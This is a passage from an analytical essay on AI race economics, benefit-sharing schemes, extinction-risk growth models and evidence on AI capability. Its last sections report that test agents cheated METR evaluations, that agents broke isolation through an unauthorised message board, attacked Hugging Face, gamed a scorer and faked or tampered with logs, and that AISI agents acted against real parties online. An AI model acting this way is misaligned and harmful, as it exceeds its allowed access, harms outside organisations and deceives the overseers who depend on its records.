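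Bova and colleagues let the clause take effect only if every competitor joins, so that companies don't wait for others to sign. Each company then compares the outcome if all sign with the outcome if none do. In their main example, with two companies, µ at 2 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster without a clause is about 23%. Pledging the whole prize removes the risk, because winning no longer gives a company a private advantage. If the companies sign before they know who is ahead, both gain as long as d is no higher than about 0.4.

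Companies have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous. With five companies, the formulas give a risk of about 45%, and signing is worthwhile for values of d up to about 0.67. A company might then sign even if it would rather see a rival win than give its own winnings away.

The clause can also fail to help. A leader far enough ahead to choose complete safety without it would give up money and gain no safety. A leader that would otherwise choose safety level s can benefit from a clause only when d is at most 1/(1 + s). If s is 0.6 and d is 0.4, pledging about 53% of the prize brings complete safety and raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.6 to 0.79. If d is 0.7 instead, no clause would benefit the leader.

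A pledge can be too small or too large. In the worked decision, a pledge of 20% leaves enmity at 0.43, so both companies still cut corners on safety. A pledge of about 77% would make being careful the better choice even against a careless rival, but each company's expected payoff would be 0.635, less than the 0.675 it gets from racing. Companies would accept a pledge of 42%, but they would still have to trust each other to be careful.

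### Different ways to divide the prize

Later models differ on whether the size of a disaster deters developers, which affects how much sharing is needed in each model. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies a race already under way, in which each developer assumes that its rival will deploy if it doesn't. A disaster then harms the leader and the follower equally, so the harm cancels out when a developer compares leading with following.

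*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) restates Tan's thresholds with the follower's share of the prize, S, as an explicit variable. Let V be the value of the prize, q the chance that deployment is safe, I the cost of deploying and D the cost of a disaster. Developers race once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)q). Deploying is worth the risk to the leader only once V exceeds (I + (1 − q)D)/((1 − S)q). Tan calls the range between the two thresholds, where developers deploy at an expected loss, the "suicide region". With I at 1, q at 0.9 and D at 10, the thresholds are as follows.

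| Follower's share | Developers race once V exceeds | Deployment is worth the risk once V exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 25% | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 33% | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 40% | 5.6 | 3.7 |

Giving the follower a third of the prize closes the region. If the loss from a disaster is ten times as large, the follower needs about 48%. Tan's other remedy is to make whoever deploys an unsafe system privately liable, which stops the loss from cancelling out. But the loss cancels out only under the assumption that holding back does not reduce the risk, and in the worked decision a team's own care does reduce it.

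In Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues' *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two states choose between pausing and racing, and winning the race carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. A "winner's advantage", W, replaces enmity. The cost of losing control, C, would be zero in the 2013 model, but here it can exceed the value of a safe win, which is 1. For two equally capable states with little uncertainty about the technology, the formulas give the value of C above which a state prefers to pause.

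| Winner's advantage | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Lowering the winner's advantage by 30% halves the threshold for a mutual pause. The threshold for pausing alone falls by about a third but is still about seven times as high as the one for a mutual pause. When the cost is between the two thresholds, both a mutual pause and a mutual race are stable, and the outcome depends on trust, as in the middle range of the worked decision.

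Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the prize that labs compete for from the value that each lab keeps whoever wins. A catastrophe at any of three labs would destroy both. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use for making AI more capable, and using more raises the risk.

| Contested prize as a share of total value | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
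|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8% | 49% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 75% | 95% | 81% |

These percentages illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the competition so that labs would spend half their computing power on research. If racing carries a 25% risk instead, competition for the prize explains 44% of the difference between racing and a common speed limit, down from 65% (averaging two ways of doing the calculation).

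A tax could shrink the contested prize. In the middle row, the prize is worth three times what each lab keeps, so taxing away two thirds of it would move the labs to the top row, even if they cared nothing about the people who received the money. The windfall clause, by contrast, has no effect if companies put no value on the donation. In the windfall clause model, a loser's payoff from a rival's win shrinks along with the winner's profits, so a pledge that nobody values reduces both equally. In Gan's model, each lab instead has its own business to fall back on.

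In the worked decision, suppose enmity is 0.5 because the losing team keeps a business worth 0.5. A 25% tax on the winner's prize reduces it from 1 to 0.75, so the loser gets two thirds as much as the winner. Enmity falls to 0.33, and care becomes the better choice. A 25% tax on both teams' payoffs would leave enmity at 0.5. Public sharing can therefore make a race safer even if developers aren't generous, but the tax has to target the winner's prize.

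Audits are less effective in Gan's model because labs respond by speeding up. If every lab had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, to slow labs only a little. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. If one lab slowed down alone, it would achieve about 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three labs in the model.

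### Openness

Publishing AI research is another way to share. In his 2017 slides, *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, Bostrom estimates the leader's advantage over its nearest follower at perhaps a couple of years if developers share little, a few months if they share a lot, and nothing if they share everything. A smaller advantage makes it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits, but it also leaves the leader less time for precautions. Bostrom writes "doom" next to the possibility that a finished system needs substantial further work to make it safe, and next to the possibility that it runs noticeably worse when operated safely. In either case, a developer with no advantage would fall behind by being careful.

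The 2013 model gives the same result when everyone knows everyone's capability, because the leader's safety level is its lead in capability divided by enmity (Δ/e). With enmity at 0.5, a lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.8. If openness cuts the lead to 0.1, safety falls to 0.2, and enmity would have to fall to 0.125 to bring it back to 0.8. So openness helps on balance only if it, or some other form of sharing, makes losing much less bad.

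In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom judges that developers' openness about their safety measures and goals is plausibly good for both present and future generations. In his slides, he recommends openness for now and preparation for later collaboration. Leading groups would coordinate or pool their research, become able to withhold science and algorithms until sharing them was safe, and "credibly commit to sharing benefits and influence". Bostrom would therefore keep sharing the benefits even while sharing the technology was too dangerous.

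Gan reaches almost the opposite conclusion about an ideal form of openness, in which every lab publishes its capability findings at once. No lab can get ahead, so they all slow to the pace that a common rule would set. Gan also notes that real releases come late, leave out private research and reach foreign rivals. The two results concern different choices. Gan models how fast labs advance a shared body of research, with safety spending held fixed, while Bostrom worries about what developers do once they all have a finished system and one of them can still gain by running it without precautions.

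### Promises, power and hidden progress

All these results about sharing assume that the winner pays. Bova and colleagues show that companies would often still prefer the clause to no clause after learning who is ahead, and they treat this as evidence that the clause is credible. But that finding covers only the period before someone wins. With half the prize pledged and d at 0.4, the winner has 0.8 after paying, compared with 1 after defaulting. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings.

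A promise to share the winnings has less effect if teams doubt it will be kept, even before anyone breaks it. In the worked decision, the expected pledge has to be at least 42%, so a promise of 50% works only if both teams think there is at least an 83% chance it will be paid. A team that secretly plans to default compares a payoff of 1 for winning with 0.55 for losing to a rival that keeps its promise. Its enmity is the difference, 0.45, so the team cuts safety.

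Kapelko points out that windfall clauses need an enforcer with coercive power, and that nobody has such power over rival states. Kapelko instead proposes a voluntary broker that would help labs pool resources and charge them a fee to fund alignment research. But pooling would also speed the labs up, and the proposal fails if too much of the funded research makes AI more capable instead of safer.

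Money may also be the wrong thing to share. Suppose a team's enmity is 0.6, of which 0.2 is lost income and 0.4 is lost influence over what happens next. Sharing all the money would still leave enmity at 0.4, and the team would still cut safety. Tan assumes that the loser of a race between states could lose its sovereignty, and a dividend would not make up for that. Roussel and colleagues also count hostility and military consequences as part of the winner's advantage. For rivals like these, a promise to share would have to include some of the power, perhaps through joint control of the system. Power is harder to divide than profits and easier for the winner to take back.

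The models also differ on whether rivals should be able to see each other's progress. In the 2013 model, knowing more about capabilities usually adds to the danger. But *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. In its model, two firms can change speed at any time, safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and the risk of disaster grows once the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge. The firms race when the risk is low. Both racing and restraint are stable at intermediate risk, and only restraint is stable at high risk.

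In that model, a firm holds back partly because its rival would respond if it raced ahead. The longer a firm can hide its progress, the bigger the lead it can build before the rival notices. In the 2013 model, teams choose once and can't respond, so they use information only to decide when to gamble. Real developers can respond, which favours the newer result, but both models are about observing capabilities, and precautions may be harder to observe. A promise to share has an advantage here because it changes what a team wants to do even when nobody is watching. In the worked decision, once enmity is below 0.17, a team no longer needs to know whether its rival is careful.

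Experiments with people raise doubts about how well developers would weigh these payoffs. In the model from *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), two careful developers finish together and split the prize, but a careless developer that beats a careful one takes all of it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports how people played a related game. Participants often chose the unsafe option even when it carried the highest risk of losing everything, and those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead.

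*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) replays the game with language models. An unsafe move earns 1.4 points more per round than a safe one, whatever the other player does. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one. A failure wipes out only the careless player's earnings, so the game tests how willing players are to risk their own earnings, not everyone's survival. The experiment varied the size of that risk, but testing the argument for sharing would require varying how the players split the prize.

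### What would have to be measured

Applying the worked decision to a real company requires knowing how much time the company gains by skipping a given precaution, how much that improves its chance of winning, and how much it adds to the risk of disaster. It also requires knowing how large the company's leaders think the added risk is. If they believe that cutting safety to 0.9 adds only a 2% risk, they would gain by cutting it at any enmity above 0.07, instead of 0.35. To deter them, sharing would have to make them almost indifferent to who won, and convincing them of the true risk might be easier.

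Enmity could be estimated in parts. The financial part might show up in how far a lab's valuation falls when a rival releases a better model, or in how much of their wealth the lab's leaders hold in its shares. The part that comes from power is harder to observe, though negotiators could learn something about it from what a company or a state refuses to trade for money. Estimating a windfall clause's effect would also require knowing how much companies value what the recipients get, and how likely they think a rival is to keep its word.

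None of these models estimates such quantities from developers' behaviour. Gan relies on one group's scenario, and Roussel and colleagues base their 15% on surveys of researchers. The models can show which kinds of sharing would push developers towards caution, but not yet how large a share would be enough.

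## Growth models: how the division of gains changes the risk worth taking

A race can push developers to take risks that everyone else shares. Whether the public has reason to accept those risks depends partly on what it gets in return. Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, still counted existential risk from AI among the topics economists had neglected. The growth models below weigh AI's gains against a chance of extinction, but they use average consumption. Their answers change a great deal when some people gain and others don't.

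### Consumption against survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% for each year that people use it. Each year of use also carries a 1% chance of killing everyone, a figure he acknowledges he made up. To weigh the gain against the risk, he values a year of life at about $250,000, based on Americans' willingness to pay for safety. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

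Let u(c) be the satisfaction a person gets in a year from consumption c, and u′(c) the satisfaction that one more unit would add. If g is the growth rate and δ the yearly risk, another year of AI adds g × c × u′(c) and costs δ × u(c) on average. It is worth having as long as

u(c)/(c × u′(c)) ≤ g/δ.

The left side, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, is six today. The right side is 10% divided by 1%, or ten. As people get richer, an extra dollar means less to them and life becomes worth more dollars, so the left side rises. They should stop using the AI once the left side reaches ten.

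How soon that happens depends on relative risk aversion, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of AI use | Final consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
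| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right side falls to five, which is below six, so people shouldn't use the AI at all, whichever γ is right. Jones's point is that reasonable assumptions can lead to answers ranging from taking a one-in-three gamble to stopping immediately. He doesn't claim to know whether society should shut AI down.

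### When AI also extends life

In Jones's second model, people face a single risk of extinction at the start. If they survive it, consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%. He also considers an AI that cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and an AI that immediately delivers infinite consumption. The table gives the largest risk of extinction worth taking in each case.

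| Risk aversion (γ) | Faster growth | Infinite consumption | Faster growth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, satisfaction from consumption has a ceiling. Today's average American is already fairly close to it, so even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk of extinction. Longer life has no such ceiling, because an extra year alive is the same kind of good as the years that extinction would take away.

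Jones's formula can also separate the benefit of better medicine from that of extra income. With γ at 2, halving the death rate while consumption keeps growing at 2% would by itself justify a risk of about 26%. Someone who expects only the medicine would therefore accept far more risk than someone who expects only the extra income. Access to treatment may matter much more than a dividend for winning people's consent.

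The result for longer lives is sensitive to the discount rate. In the case of infinite consumption with γ at 2, Jones lowers the rate until the far future counts almost as much as the present. This reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't extend life, since extinction would destroy a more valuable future, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI does. Few people who care about future generations would accept a 91% risk of extinction, which is a reason to distrust the calculation at such low discount rates.

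### What one person would accept

Jones gives everyone the same consumption, so the number of people cancels out of his first model. But the same reasoning works for one person at a time. Let u₀ be a person's yearly satisfaction without AI and u₁ the satisfaction with it, and count death as zero. The person should accept a risk p only if

(1 − p) × u₁ ≥ u₀,

so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − u₀/u₁.

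The following illustrative figures use Jones's approach but aren't from his paper. Here c is a person's consumption as a multiple of today's American average. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, satisfaction is 6 + ln c when γ is 1 and 7 − 1/c when γ is 2. Both formulas give 6 today. If a person's consumption rises tenfold, the first formula gives 8.3, so the largest risk worth taking is 1 − 6/8.3, or about 28%.

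| Change in consumption | Highest acceptable risk (γ = 1) | Highest acceptable risk (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Rises by $1,000 a year | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Doubles | 10% | 8% |
| Rises tenfold | 28% | 13% |

A person who expects no gain has reason to oppose any risk, including risks that an owner would gladly take, and someone who expects to lose half their consumption has reason to oppose even a perfectly safe AI. The $1,000 a year that Sanders expects his fund to pay would compensate an average American for a risk of about one in 250.

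The rule can also be turned round to show how much more a person would have to consume in return for a given risk.

| Risk of extinction | Extra consumption needed (γ = 1) | Extra consumption needed (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 6% |
| 5% | 37% | 46% |
| 10% | 95% | 200% |
| 15% | 188% | No amount is enough |

When the risk is low, either making AI safer or sharing more of the gains can win a person's agreement. Cutting the risk from 5% to 1% reduces the payment needed from more than a third of the person's consumption to about a sixteenth. If γ is 2, though, no payment can make up for a risk above about 14%. Safety then has to come first, at least for anyone who is asked to agree and wants only consumption from AI.

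These calculations concern only people's preferences about risk. An owner who would accept a 13% risk for himself has no obvious right to impose it on others, and governments often allow or forbid risks for reasons that have little to do with what their citizens would accept. The rule also leaves out what people want for their children. Jones notes that his planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and they would set lower limits on risk.

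### Rich owners and poor workers

Owners are usually already rich before they gain from AI, which complicates the comparison. Jones observes that poorer people should be more willing to gamble for higher living standards, because extra consumption is worth more to them. The same illustration shows how large this difference in willingness could be.

| Consumption today | Change | Highest acceptable risk (γ = 1) | Highest acceptable risk (γ = 2) |
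|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | Doubles | 12% | 17% |
| $20,000 | Rises tenfold | 30% | 26% |
| $400,000 | Doubles | 8% | 0.7% |
| $400,000 | Rises tenfold | 22% | 1.3% |

With γ at 2, a worker who consumes half the average and expects to double that would accept a much larger risk than a rich owner who expects to consume ten times as much. The owner would accept only slightly more risk than a worker who expects no gain. If owners seem eager to gamble, either extra consumption loses value more slowly for them than a γ of 2 implies, or they want something else from AI, such as power, fame or a cure for a disease.

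The formula doesn't work for the very poor. When γ is 2, satisfaction turns negative below about $5,700 a year, which absurdly implies that billions of people would be better off dead. The case for being more willing to gamble is therefore more believable for a low-paid American than for a subsistence farmer.

Broad sharing could therefore make the public more willing to accept dangerous AI. In the race models, by contrast, sharing the winnings usually made developers more careful. A government that promised everyone a large dividend might reduce the pressure on companies to race while also weakening the public's resistance to a risky launch.

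### What an average hides

Suppose ten people each consume 1 unit, and AI would raise their total from 10 units to 100. They could share the gain equally and have 10 units each, or one owner could take all of it and have 91 while the other nine stayed at 1. Average consumption is 10 units in both cases, so a model that uses only the average gives the same answer for both, while a planner who adds up the satisfaction of all ten people gets very different answers.

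| Who gets the gain | Highest acceptable risk (γ = 1) | Highest acceptable risk (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| All ten equally | 28% | 13% |
| One owner | 7% | 1.6% |

Using the average would overstate the acceptable risk fourfold in the first column and eightfold in the second. If the ten people voted in the unequal case, nine would reject any risk. The planner has no special dislike of inequality, and the limit falls only because the owner's ninetieth unit adds very little, while extinction would take everything from all ten people.

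### Growth as a route to safety

Jones compares AI with a world that would otherwise be safe. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) start from a world that is already dangerous, where stopping technological progress also carries risk. If a dangerous stage of technology carries a 0.1% risk each year and lasts 20 years, the total risk is about 2%. Halving the time spent in that stage cuts the total to about 1%.

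They call this state risk because it comes from living with a technology, whereas transition risk comes from developing one. If each new invention carries a fixed 1% risk, ten inventions carry the same total risk whether they are developed in one year or a hundred. But running many experiments at once could make each more dangerous, in which case faster development would increase the total risk. According to a passage from the paper's December 2025 version, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the safest growth rate may be limited in that case but remains above zero as long as there is any state risk. In that version's abstract, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write that the safest rate "may easily be high".

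Growth also helps in a second way, by changing how much risk a planner accepts. In a poor society, the planner adopts risky technologies as they arrive because people badly need the consumption. In a rich society, extra consumption matters less and there is more to lose, so the planner gives up a growing share of output for safety. The yearly risk therefore rises and then falls. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, it is about 0.1% today and peaks roughly 25 years from now, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of the inputs to make the curve easy to see, so the direction of the effect deserves more weight than its size.

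The models leave out distribution because the planner acts for a single typical household, or for a growing population whose members all consume the same amount. In the ten-person example with γ at 2, society would give up more for safety if only the owner got rich than if everyone shared the gains equally. To remove a 1% risk of extinction, a person who consumes 1 unit would permanently give up about 6% of it, a person who consumes 10 units about 41%, and the owner, who consumes 91 units, about 86%. Ten people with 10 units each would together give up about 41 units, whereas the owner and the nine others would give up about 79.

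So the demand for safety can grow without broad sharing, but in the unequal society nearly all of it comes from one person. If the owner decides to gamble, the nine others, who also want to live, can offer only about half a unit in total. Before the gains arrive, the owner would accept a risk of about 14% to get them, but becomes extremely careful only afterwards.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that the planner chooses the best policy, or at least that policy eventually responds to what people are willing to pay for safety. They acknowledge that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse the result. A race between developers, in which each gains by cutting safety, is an obvious example of such a failure. They also say they are not arguing against strict regulation of dangerous technologies.

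### Abundance with AI in charge

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach the most cautious conclusion. ("P(doom)" is the informal name for the chance that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment.) They argue that an economic explosion requires an AI takeover, since slow human decisions would otherwise hold back production. In their best outcome, the AI making the important decisions has the right goals and can correct them as it learns more. They compare growth of 1.75% a year under human control with perhaps 30% under AI. In this model, people can't have both control and the largest possible gains, and they have to choose before the takeover because they can't interfere afterwards.

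Growiec and Prettner find that, in their baseline with γ at 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, a planner should accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. That is far below Jones's 4.9%, even though Jones uses a higher risk aversion and much slower growth. Most of the gap comes from how Growiec and Prettner value life. Their published results match their formulas if today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life stops being worth living. For someone who spends $47,000 a year, that level would be about one dollar a year. With γ at 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption. The last column below shows the results of their calculation with Jones's value of six years instead.

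| Risk aversion (γ) | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Highest acceptable risk | The same with a value of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

The 0.28% figure is therefore a weak basis for policy. Their argument for spending more on safety holds up much better. With γ at 1 and a 10% risk of immediate extinction, they find that the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove the risk. With Jones's value of life, the planner would still give up about 80%.

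Growiec and Prettner's paper, revised in April 2026, brings inequality and catastrophe into one framework. Its general measure of welfare has a setting for how much inequality matters. At one extreme, named after John Rawls, only the worst-off person counts. In the ten-person example with γ at 2, a Rawlsian planner would accept a 13% risk if everyone shared the gain and no risk at all if one owner took it. But Growiec and Prettner set inequality aside before they calculate anything, so their percentages, like those of Jones and of Trammell and Aschenbrenner, describe a society in which everyone gains as much as the average person. They do warn that even an AI with broadly good goals could leave many people badly off, because it would disagree with those people about what division is fair.

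Growiec and Prettner also doubt that a planner will make the decision. A few political leaders and heads of AI companies probably will, and Growiec and Prettner think these people's careers suggest unusually little fear of such risks. They use the results for γ at or below 1 to represent a world in which such people decide for everyone. In their baseline, lowering γ from 1.5 to 1 raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to 45%. This increase does not account for any difference between the deciders' share of the gains and everyone else's.

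## Evidence from AI systems: whether gains arrive and control holds

The growth economists had to assume how much AI would add to people's incomes and how likely it was to kill them. Researchers can measure smaller versions of both in current systems by testing how reliably the systems do useful work, measuring what firms gain from it, and investigating cases in which the systems did things nobody had authorised.

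### Longer tasks and lower reliability

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a human expert needs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR gives each model over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts an 80% chance.

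Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

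Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% shortens the tasks the models can complete by a factor of five to ten. Between the two Claude models, the 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon rose by about 40%. The confidence intervals are wide enough that this difference could be chance, and METR finds that the two horizons follow very similar trends over the years.

If h is the 50% horizon, t the length of a task and p the chance of success, the curve has the form

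p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β,

where β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At 80%, the left side is 4. For Opus 4.6, h is 720 minutes and t is 70, so β is about 0.6. The same curve would put the 90% horizon at about 18 minutes and the 99% horizon at about 19 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% figures, because it would need many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken ones could change the answer.

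The 90% figure is doubtful too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that AI systems have almost as much trouble with 2-minute tasks as with 30-minute ones, and that difficulty rises steadily for longer tasks. A small change in the required success rate could therefore move the horizon from 30 minutes to 2 minutes.

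How much reliability matters depends on how long the work takes to check. Suppose a person who could do a task in an hour instead checks an AI's attempt, and redoes the task if the attempt is wrong.

| Time needed to check | Average time if AI succeeds 80% of the time | Average time if AI succeeds 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 27 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 45 minutes | 57 minutes | 75 minutes |

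In the bottom right cell, the person would have been better off without the AI. People can do better than these averages if they know which tasks to hand over. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who can recognise in advance the tasks it always completes gets most of the gain with little waste.

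### Clean tests and messy work

In May 2026, when METR added a result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it also added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Its tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people who set the human baseline times were skilled but new to each task, so an employee who already knew the project might have been much faster. When METR judged a model's work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks, performance dropped substantially.

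Cheating is a further complication. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. (OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.)

In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Some are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models remain weaker on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Epoch AI, a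 research organisation, tried six models, including the two that lead its capabilities index, on its own everyday work. None met its standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) succeed at tasks in its own research. Between March and October, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks needing two to four hours of human work, and from 13% to 35% on tasks needing four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

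The technology writer Ramez Naam uses such figures to argue that benchmarks badly exaggerate what AI can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's data for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolations on METR's scale give task lengths 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap comes from differences in human speed, since an expert in a particular field may work up to ten times as fast as METR's testers, but that would still leave a factor of three or four. Some of the remainder could be extrapolation error, because Naam compares real work with a projected horizon rather than one METR measured. His figures are a good reason to distrust claims that AI can already do a week's work unsupervised, but a weaker reason to expect little from it later,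 since OpenAI's success rate on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

### From more code to more income

Even work that AI does well may add little to what people finally use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They combined records of the developers' output with data on their use of AI tools. In a matched event study, they compared developers before and after they adopted a tool with similar developers who had not adopted it. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits, the saved changes that make up a software project, by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

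Commits rose 180%, but projects rose 50% and releases only 30%, so each release took more than twice as many commits as before. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage.

They attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks. Somebody still has to decide what to build, review it and release it, and Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. If we use that value in the production function from the argument about capital and wages, with AI effort in place of capital and equal shares at the start, unlimited AI effort would raise output by just 26% if human effort stayed the same. Nearly all the income would go to the people doing the human part. Unreliable AI therefore limits the gains but protects workers' share of them. That protection lasts only until AI can also do the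 reviewing and releasing.

Large companies are also using more AI agents. The consultancy McKinsey collected 1,719 survey responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Use may be more limited than the word "scaling" implies, since no more than 12% of all respondents were scaling agents in any one business function.

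Greater use of AI does not necessarily raise a company's profits. Tinkoff and colleagues find that companies are still trying to capture more of the benefits that employees already get from using AI individually. If all the firms in a market use agents and then cut their prices, customers benefit but no firm reports a higher profit. These gains reach workers and customers without redistribution, but a government can't tax them as profits. If Malaysia financed its fund from company profits, the fund would receive nothing from these gains.

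Research at AI companies may be an exception to the pattern. After investigating Anthropic for 11 weeks, METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. As of October 2026, METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Naam notes that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano can explain much of it by increased spending and other inputs. Here, too, the final effect is much smaller than the effect on individual tasks. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said in informal polls and interviews that it made them about 12 times as productive.

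### Two incidents in July 2026

Between 7 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill went outside their assigned task and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents, each supposed to work in isolation, had been communicating through an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

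The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes that within four hours the agents had a way to cheat on every task, and that they then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. The agents also tried to tamper with logs. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were fake, which is worrying because people rely on such records to find out what an AI system has done.

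The second incident happened at the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI reported in August that agents had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet 19 times, across 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test. Its technical paper, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, dates the activity from 25 to 28 July. Willison (2026) reports that the attempts failed and caused no known harm.

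Ten of 122 runs is about 8%, but with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 4.5% to 14%. The rate in ordinary use may be very different, because the testers had switched off safety filters and given the agents a hacking task. Most of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the rest from GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which the public could buy in the form tested, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*.

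In both incidents the agents acted against the intentions of the people responsible, but they were beyond those people's control only until someone noticed. AISI contained its agents within about an hour of discovering the problem, but by then the activity had been going on for up to three days. The ability to switch a system off was therefore of little use until someone knew about the problem.

Neither group of agents appears to have been seeking money or lasting power. The Hugging Face agents were trying to get a good score by means their operators had not allowed. A system with an ordinary goal like this can still cause serious harm if it pursues that goal by using other people's computers without permission.

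### How much reassurance developers' tests provide

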